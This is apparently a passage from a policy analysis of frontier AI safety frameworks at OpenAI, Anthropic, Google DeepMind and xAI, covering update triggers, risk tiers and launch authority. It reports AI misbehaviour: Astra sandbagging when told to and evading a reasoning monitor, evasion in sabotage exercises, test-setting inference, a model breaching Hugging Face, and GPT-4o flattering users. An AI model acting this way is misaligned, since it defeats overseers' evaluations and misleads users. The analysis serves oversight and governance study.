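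The review replied that Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equivalent of Deep Think at launch if outsiders could build one, and tested Deep Think itself if they couldn't. It adds that much of the difficulty of spending heavily is working out how, so a ready-made product gives malicious users more ability in practice. Brown's proposal is a good one for future models, but it doesn't excuse a company that hasn't yet tested that way.

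Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a condition for when an updated model needs a further assessment. The model must still meet the old test, but Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The 2025 edition gave this only as the explanation for the rule. The changelog mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". The practical difference may be small, since the 2025 text already let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". Still, Google's position from February fits the new wording much better than the old.

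The new edition also settles some questions that the launch manager's policy left open. Two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, although outsiders can't observe which run a model came from. The company may give a small number of trusted testers a preview without the full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk, much as some government rules exempt pilot programs.

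### Models used only inside the company

A trigger that depends on release never applies to a model that stays inside the company. Employees may use such a model for months to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model widely used at an AI company could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

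Company texts differ considerably in which models and updates they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally".

| Company | Internal use that the text covers | When the company must act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Some cases", and only for risks from models getting around oversight | No deadline specific to internal use |
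| Anthropic | Models that it determines could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of that determination |
| Google DeepMind | "High-risk" uses, such as automating AI research, by models that have reached a relevant threshold | Reviews the remaining risk before the use begins |
| xAI | No separate rule; the 2025 text promised a review before "extensive rollout" | Only a general promise that risks will be acceptable before use |

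Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis runs from the day it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, not from the day employees start using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company made the determination on 20 April, it could publish on 20 May, after more than eleven weeks of use, and still meet the deadline. The policy also requires Anthropic's regular Risk Reports to cover any internal model that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This requirement leaves less room for judgement because staff would know whether such use was happening.

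OpenAI's wording is the hardest to apply because the document doesn't list the cases it covers. An employee with a new internal model can't tell from it whether anyone has to assess the model before colleagues start using it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

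Google's rule is the strongest of the four as written, because it requires a review before the risky use. Its weak point is how Google finds out that a model has reached a threshold. The framework requires the relevant assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but for a model used only internally, Google promises only to manage risk "as appropriate". A model could therefore be doing sensitive work before anyone has established that the rule applies to it.

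### The cost of testing every update

Broad triggers create a lot of work for testers, because developers produce many versions of a model. If a full assessment took six weeks and the company shipped an update every two weeks, the testers would always have three assessments under way and little time to improve any of them.

Anthropic's experience with testing every three months offers some support for this worry. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without these techniques can miss a dangerous capability. However, Anthropic did not show that the schedule caused these gaps. The revised policy lengthened the interval between tests and also required testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a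 measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training.

A narrow trigger for new assessments is safest when the last assessment found the model well below the danger thresholds. Google's alert thresholds should provide this margin, since they flag a model that might reach a danger threshold before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached several alert thresholds, so by this reasoning Deep Think was a poor candidate for skipping an assessment.

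Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each raise a score by four points may each look immaterial, but together they raise it by twenty. Under its 2026 text, Google handles this well by comparing a new version with the last one it fully assessed, not with the version just before. OpenAI's text is looser. Every six months, OpenAI reviews whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, and it considers none necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That avoids writing reports that are out of date almost immediately, but releases are sometimes delayed, and the next scheduled review may be months away.

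A company can keep costs down by running a light test on every update and a full assessment only when the light test finds a large change. Google does roughly this after post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run. OpenAI and xAI describe light tests in very similar language, and both list the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for them, but they say only that they "may" run them. The cost of full assessments is a good reason not to repeat them for every update, but it doesn't explain why the light tests are optional.

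## How AI companies turn test results into a risk tier

Once a safety framework covers a model, staff have to place it in a risk tier. Frameworks usually define tiers by what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon. The only direct test would be to let someone try, so testers measure something safer, and someone then judges what the scores imply about the real danger.

### From a threat to a tier

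OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail to follow this process from start to finish. The tiers come from OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds for each risk, "High" and "Critical". The table shows the process applied to Astra and biological weapons.

| Step | Astra and biological weapons | Where OpenAI has discretion |
|---|---|---|
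| Threat description | Someone with basic scientific training makes a known biological weapon | Which threats to study |
| Threshold text | High: the model gives such a novice "meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | How much help is meaningful |
| Substitute test | Four tests of troubleshooting in the laboratory | Which skill stands in for the threat |
| Result | Three scores above the line, one below | Where to draw the lines and how to count refusals |
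| Can OpenAI rule it out? | No | How many low scores would be enough |
| Overall judgement | Staff also consider expert probing, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies | How much weight each gets |
| Tier | High, as a precaution | Whether doubt leads to the higher or the lower tier |

OpenAI chose troubleshooting because it thinks novices fail mainly in the laboratory, where they lack the hands-on knowledge to work out why an experiment went wrong. It compares a model's scores with four "indicative thresholds". Three are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score someone would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

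| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of what Astra knows. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a user might extract with a jailbreak. On the tacit knowledge test, counting refusals this way determines whether Astra scores above or below the threshold.

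The choice of tests also matters. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and the one on unpublished protocols, because models may now score too well on them for the results to be informative. Both are among the three tests that Astra passed. Without them, Astra would have one score above its threshold and one below, and would look like a much closer case. Given the uncertainty, OpenAI chose the stricter tier, but said that further laboratory studies might change the rating.

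### Why tests are better at ruling an ability out

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that failing some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has, because each test covers only one part of the threat. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot an experiment probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that can may still fail at some other stage, and so may the novice.

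Ruling out an ability this way assumes that the ingredient is necessary and that the score reflects the best the model can do. The second assumption is hard to guarantee, because better prompts or software can draw out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound alone can't rule out an ability, so a company that relies on low scores also needs a margin between the score and the threshold.

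OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold scaling buffer between the tested model and the threshold, but Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science could not support a precise buffer. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the right place but leaves more to the judgement of whoever accepts the argument.

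OpenAI relied on low scores when it decided that Astra was not Critical in biology. That threshold concerns helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human help. All four current tests came out below their lines:

- On predicting which variants of a virus shell will package properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600.
- On predicting how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60.
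- On predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, its best version scored 0.45 against 0.75.
- On predicting how a virus and its host evolve together, where lower is better, its best version scored 12.58 against 9.40.

OpenAI calls the lines for the last three "difficult" to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The first score is fairly close to its line, which OpenAI also describes as preliminary. Outside testing by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave more mixed results. Versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that could generate usable protein designs within the limits of its task, but Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of its other tests. The uncertain lines and mixed results make Astra's rating less clear-cut than four low scores suggest, though they don't show that it is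 Critical.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired a test that asked models to pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target. OpenAI had not told the models the number of binders, but some interim versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment.

A low score is even less reassuring if the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that if it tried, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".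 The *Preparedness Framework* recommends using a cautious upper estimate of the score where sandbagging is a concern.

A test also stops being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities once every new model passes it. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for the High threshold in cybersecurity. Until testers build harder tests, the tier depends more on judgement.

### OpenAI's tiers

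OpenAI has two overlapping documents. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document describes three tiers for most risks, and the second and third closely match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
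| Cyber offence | Offers no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known kinds of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
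| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks, and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades several kinds of monitoring | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

The cyber tiers are the most developed, and OpenAI calls them "measurable thresholds" that it uses for decisions. They still contain words that someone has to interpret, such as "reasonably" and "many". The first tier is also very broad, covering both a model that adds nothing and one that materially helps an attack in progress.

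OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. They are also harder to apply, because the second tier combines two abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Astra, for example, could sandbag undetected when told to, and it sometimes evaded monitors in sabotage exercises. But in another exercise, a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack on a decoy. Whether these results amount to reliably evading detection is a matter of opinion. The Astra card's summary of ratings doesn't settle the question, because it follows the older framework and covers only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement.

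For manipulation, the document refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't describe one, so no finding about manipulation moves a model into a stricter class. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release handles risks such as influence operations better than testing before release. This is reasonable, because the harm from propaganda depends heavily on who spreads it and how widely. But a company could also base tiers on what monitoring finds, such as the number or reach of the campaigns it detects.

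The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content effective enough to get almost anyone to act on it. The second version dropped the category because OpenAI thought it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society must deal with much of the problem but says OpenAI should still track it.

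The two documents also define severe harm very differently. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Capability thresholds derived from the newer definition should be lower, but the top cyber tier has almost the same wording in both documents. This suggests that OpenAI kept its existing thresholds instead of deriving new ones.

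### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A tier has no effect unless staff can tell which duties come with it. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that the company rated High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed in February 2026 over what that rating required.

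The *Preparedness Framework* lists three main requirements for a model with this rating. OpenAI must secure the model, have safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

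OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model, where it wrote that the misalignment safeguards were needed only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that the model lacked such autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

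The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes risks, which explains that a model with both abilities might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. In a separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still researching, the entry on autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any main category.

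The critics' reading is more natural than OpenAI's, because a launch manager who looked up the requirement would find a safeguard and when to use it, with no further condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. OpenAI's reading does have some support in the text. The safeguards column has "risk-specific" in its heading, so a reader could pair each safeguard with a risk, and the only risk from misalignment in that row involves autonomy. The entry in the other table might likewise apply only to models that have shown autonomy.

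However, the requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers would not by itself breach it. To confirm the critics' reading, an outsider would need to know how widely employees were using the model and which safeguards were in place at the time.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it makes a firm duty depend on long-range autonomy, which nobody can measure well. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability on proxy tests and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the ability was absent, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

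OpenAI thus resolved the uncertainties about the rule and the model in the way that required less of the company. Both decisions may have been sincere, but the Midas Project is right that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which would have taken one added phrase. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Astra's Critical rating

Six months later, OpenAI handled a similar uncertainty in the opposite way. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI began tightening its controls without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level.

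Over the next few weeks, tests produced the evidence for a Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

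Here the tests did more than rule out capabilities, because they measured something close to what the threshold text describes: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. Testers can do this safely in an isolated environment, but they can't do the same with a biological weapon. OpenAI still had to decide whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems, but it relied on judgement much less than it did in biology.

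At the Critical tier, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and let work that met them continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

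Whether this satisfied the instruction depends on whether OpenAI had already "specified" the standard. If the new security requirements were that standard, work that complied with them could continue. Otherwise, the instruction required a complete halt until OpenAI finished writing the standard. The August account is consistent with either reading, because it describes OpenAI as having "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over several weeks. The instruction also stops applying once the safeguards are written down, even if they aren't yet in place. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and it probably matters more in practice.

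The rating's effect is also hard to separate from that of an incident shortly before it, in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of the breach, OpenAI had already paused some training and expanded its monitoring, which it required for training and evaluation runs that used tools. But OpenAI specifically attributes a later change to the rating. After 7 August, it extended the monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, although the figure varies a lot. The company accepted this substantial cost and linked it to the tier, which is fairly good evidence that the rating had some binding force.

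OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating. A Critical model can go to customers if OpenAI judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI made that judgement in the same announcement as the rating. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch. The company initially limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity features. The top tier made development slower and more expensive, but OpenAI still decided how much risk was acceptable.

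The main difference between the Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex decisions was what OpenAI assumed when it was uncertain. It treated Astra as Critical because it couldn't rule out the capability, but treated Codex as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated any. The evidence was not equally strong, which may justify some of the difference. But OpenAI had no written rule requiring the cautious assumption in both cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to such a rule when it mentions that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold it couldn't rule out. But this only describes past practice, so OpenAI could do the opposite next time without violating it.

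OpenAI has been slow to update its documents to match its practice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its guidelines for training.

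### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are harder to test than those for cyberattacks, because they concern the pace of a whole field or company. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, as long as automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

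Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls the "effective scale-up". Doubling the pace means making two such years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the effective scale-up for that year is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

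This makes the threshold much higher than it may sound. A 27-fold scale-up in one year, three times the usual multiple of 9, would still fall well short of it, because that equals only a year and a half of normal progress (27 is 9 to the power of 1.5).

The example also shows why Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic gains in one (3 × 3 × 3). So if AI speeds up only the algorithmic work, that work has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double.

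OpenAI's thresholds for the same risk are quite different. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. If the baseline were the ninefold yearly scale-up in Anthropic's example, five times that pace would be 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but an AI company could probably cross Anthropic's line long before OpenAI's.

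The threshold applies precise arithmetic to imprecise quantities. Someone has to combine very different abilities into one measure of progress. Anthropic then has to compare the current pace with the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would expect without such help. Nobody can observe this second pace, and estimating it gets harder as AI does more of the research. The word "expect" also lets the company declare the threshold met based on a forecast.

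Anthropic has had to revise this definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company corrected that in April 2026. In the changelog for the July revision, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The previous threshold, AI R&D-4, had also caused problems. It concerned a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Test results became less conclusive as models approached the threshold, even though it seems easier to test than the pace of progress, since a company can give a model an entry-level researcher's tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic was relying on more subjective assessments than it liked to rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

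Anthropic worked around the problem by making one safeguard depend less on the rating. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so Opus 4.6 got a report despite its rating. "Clearly" still needs interpretation, but comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one of them could replace a junior researcher.

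## Who has the authority to approve, refuse or stop at AI companies

Once a model has a risk tier, somebody has to decide whether it goes ahead. The launch manager from the opening example needs to know whose approval to get, and a colleague who thinks the model is dangerous needs to know who can stop the launch. Company policies usually explain who can approve a launch better than who can stop it. SaferAI's researchers also found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance.

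### Who holds each role

The table separates six roles in a launch decision and shows who holds them under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Propose: ask for a decision and supply the evidence | Unnamed | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Advise: give an opinion that the decision-maker may reject | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, and usually outside experts |
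| Decide: approve or refuse | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Veto: block or reverse a decision | The board, "where necessary" | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only for some decisions |
| Interpret: settle what the policy requires | Safety Advisory Group, but only on which models the policy covers | Responsible Scaling Officer |
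| Hear an appeal: reconsider a decision when someone objects | Unnamed | Unnamed |

One person can hold several of these roles, but some combinations weaken a policy. If the person who decides whether to launch also interprets the rules, they can avoid a rule by finding that it doesn't apply. A waiver would at least record that the company had set a requirement aside.

Employees at both companies can report suspected violations of their company's policy, but neither policy names anyone who must hear an objection to a decision that complied with it. For example, a tester who believes that the chief executive followed every step correctly but accepted too much risk has no violation to report.

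Google DeepMind's framework refers to governance bodies in general terms. The February 2025 edition required approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". The 2026 edition lets the responsible internal body accept the risk of an early preview for trusted testers. Google employees may know which body that is, but outsiders can't tell whether the right one approved a launch or whether one council could overrule another.

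### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designated person, who accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision.

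The group depends heavily on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", according to the framework. The group therefore can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion, one of the few ways an advisory body can gain real power.

If the chief executive overruled the group, some employees would probably find out. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't commit to publishing the group's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the chief executive followed it.

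The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* predates the memorandum and doesn't mention this power. It also doesn't require leadership to consult the committee before a launch, so the committee might not learn of a problem until after the model is released.

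Boards can also find their formal powers hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Halting one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so the committee may meet less resistance, but its members will know that the board failed to remove him.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, leaves these gaps open. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible in the EU. A regulator can therefore tell which legal entity to pursue, but an employee still can't tell whose signature they need. The framework says a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it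 doesn't specify who approves it. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail.

The document's "Update and approval process" section has the same problem, because it never specifies who approves an update. It lists seven officers and bodies that may propose one. The legal department runs the process, and material updates go to a board committee and the Irish company's directors "for oversight".

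In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, everyone agreed that the *Preparedness Framework* covered the model, but they disagreed about whether a high cybersecurity rating alone required safeguards against misalignment. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model, but the framework gives nobody the job of settling disputes about what it requires, so the company's view prevailed by default.

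### Anthropic's "major role" condition

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what development or deployment can follow. Requiring two people is a useful check if either can refuse, but Anthropic doesn't state that either can, and its policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The officer's separate duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" suggests that the officer can refuse, though a chief executive could argue otherwise.

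The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This is better than having no interpreter, since staff know whom to ask, but the officer is then interpreting rules that limit the officer's own decisions.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision to move forward only if "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in it. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

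Extra approval makes sense here because comparisons with rivals can lower standards across the industry. OpenAI can make a similar adjustment if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but its framework doesn't require special board approval.

Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. Under the general rule on interpretation, the Responsible Scaling Officer would make that judgment, and would thus decide whether his or her own pending decision needs anyone else's approval.

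Suppose a Risk Report gives three reasons for going ahead: the safeguards stop most attacks, the model has large benefits for medicine, and two rivals already sell something similar. The executives could sincerely call the third reason secondary. But if they would not have gone ahead without it, its role was major, even if the report gave it little space. The policy doesn't include this or any other test for whether a reason played a major role.

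Anthropic solved an almost identical problem elsewhere in the same document. Some Risk Reports need outside review if they are "significantly redacted", and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each trigger that review by judging that a report meets this description. Using the same wording for "a major role" would let the board and the Trust make that decision themselves.

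The policy also requires that when Anthropic relies even "partly" on marginal risk and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its report must analyse the competition and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The board and the Trust would therefore see the argument, but only after the executives had approved the report.

The veto applies to Risk Reports, but Anthropic can release models at any time between them. When it releases a significantly more capable model, the policy requires a separate public analysis but doesn't require the board to approve that analysis. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic launch a model on a marginal risk argument in March and seek the board's explicit approval only for the Risk Report in May.

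### Approvals that were bypassed, overridden or unclear

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, but later confirmed that a small test had used it before the board reviewed it. Microsoft said the board approved the work afterwards.

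The case is old and the test was small, but it is still instructive because the joint board had the authority to approve the test, and the test went ahead without its prior approval. Approval after the fact is a much weaker control, because the board could no longer prevent the exposure and a refusal would have embarrassed two companies that depended on each other.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote in 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. If this is accurate, the directors' oversight depended on one of them asking for the documents.

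The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a different kind of failure, since nobody bypassed a reviewer. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests and trials with users looked good, and the company launched it. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and called the launch the wrong decision.

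The testers could advise on the launch but not refuse it, and they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. Excessive flattery also wasn't among the risks that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, so the Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason under the framework to intervene. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely. This was the right lesson, but it can work only if a particular person has the right to block a launch over such a concern.

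#### The preparedness team

A reorganisation can move authority without anyone amending the policy. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, dated December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set up the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described the team's job as identifying, forecasting and quantifying advanced capabilities and potential catastrophic risks.

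In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to the company, research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

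The *Financial Times* had reported that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Constantin notes that this is not in dispute. The two accounts differ only on whether several specialists who report to the same executive still make up a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could reply that Jain does, but it had not publicly named her in that role before.

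Whichever account is right, OpenAI broke no written commitment. The 2025 edition of the framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership, the board's committee and the leader of the safety organisation, but none to a Preparedness team. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a Head of Preparedness only as one of those who may propose changes to the document.

OpenAI identified Astra's possible Critical rating about a week after the reported change, which is some evidence that testing still worked. But cybersecurity was then getting more attention than any other risk. Any loss from the change would be more likely to show in an area that no specialist clearly covered, or in a dispute where one senior person had to argue against a launch, and outsiders would have difficulty seeing either.

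### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work in 2026. Stopping set both companies back, so these decisions are a better test of who has authority than routine approvals are.

| Pause | Who ordered it | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Unnamed | No |
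| OpenAI, from 7 August: Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Unnamed | Partly |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training of its most capable models | Unnamed | No |
| Anthropic, from 30 November: at least six weeks' delay to its next frontier model | Announced by the chief executive, Dario Amodei | No |

OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The company said on 18 August that it had wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The *Preparedness Framework* did not require the pause. When OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework requires it only to check that evidence and review the safeguards. OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

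The Astra pause is the one most plausibly based on written policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, which is partly right. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its controls, and pausing work that didn't meet them was a natural way to enforce them. But the framework's instruction to halt didn't clearly apply yet, because OpenAI had not confirmed the Critical rating.

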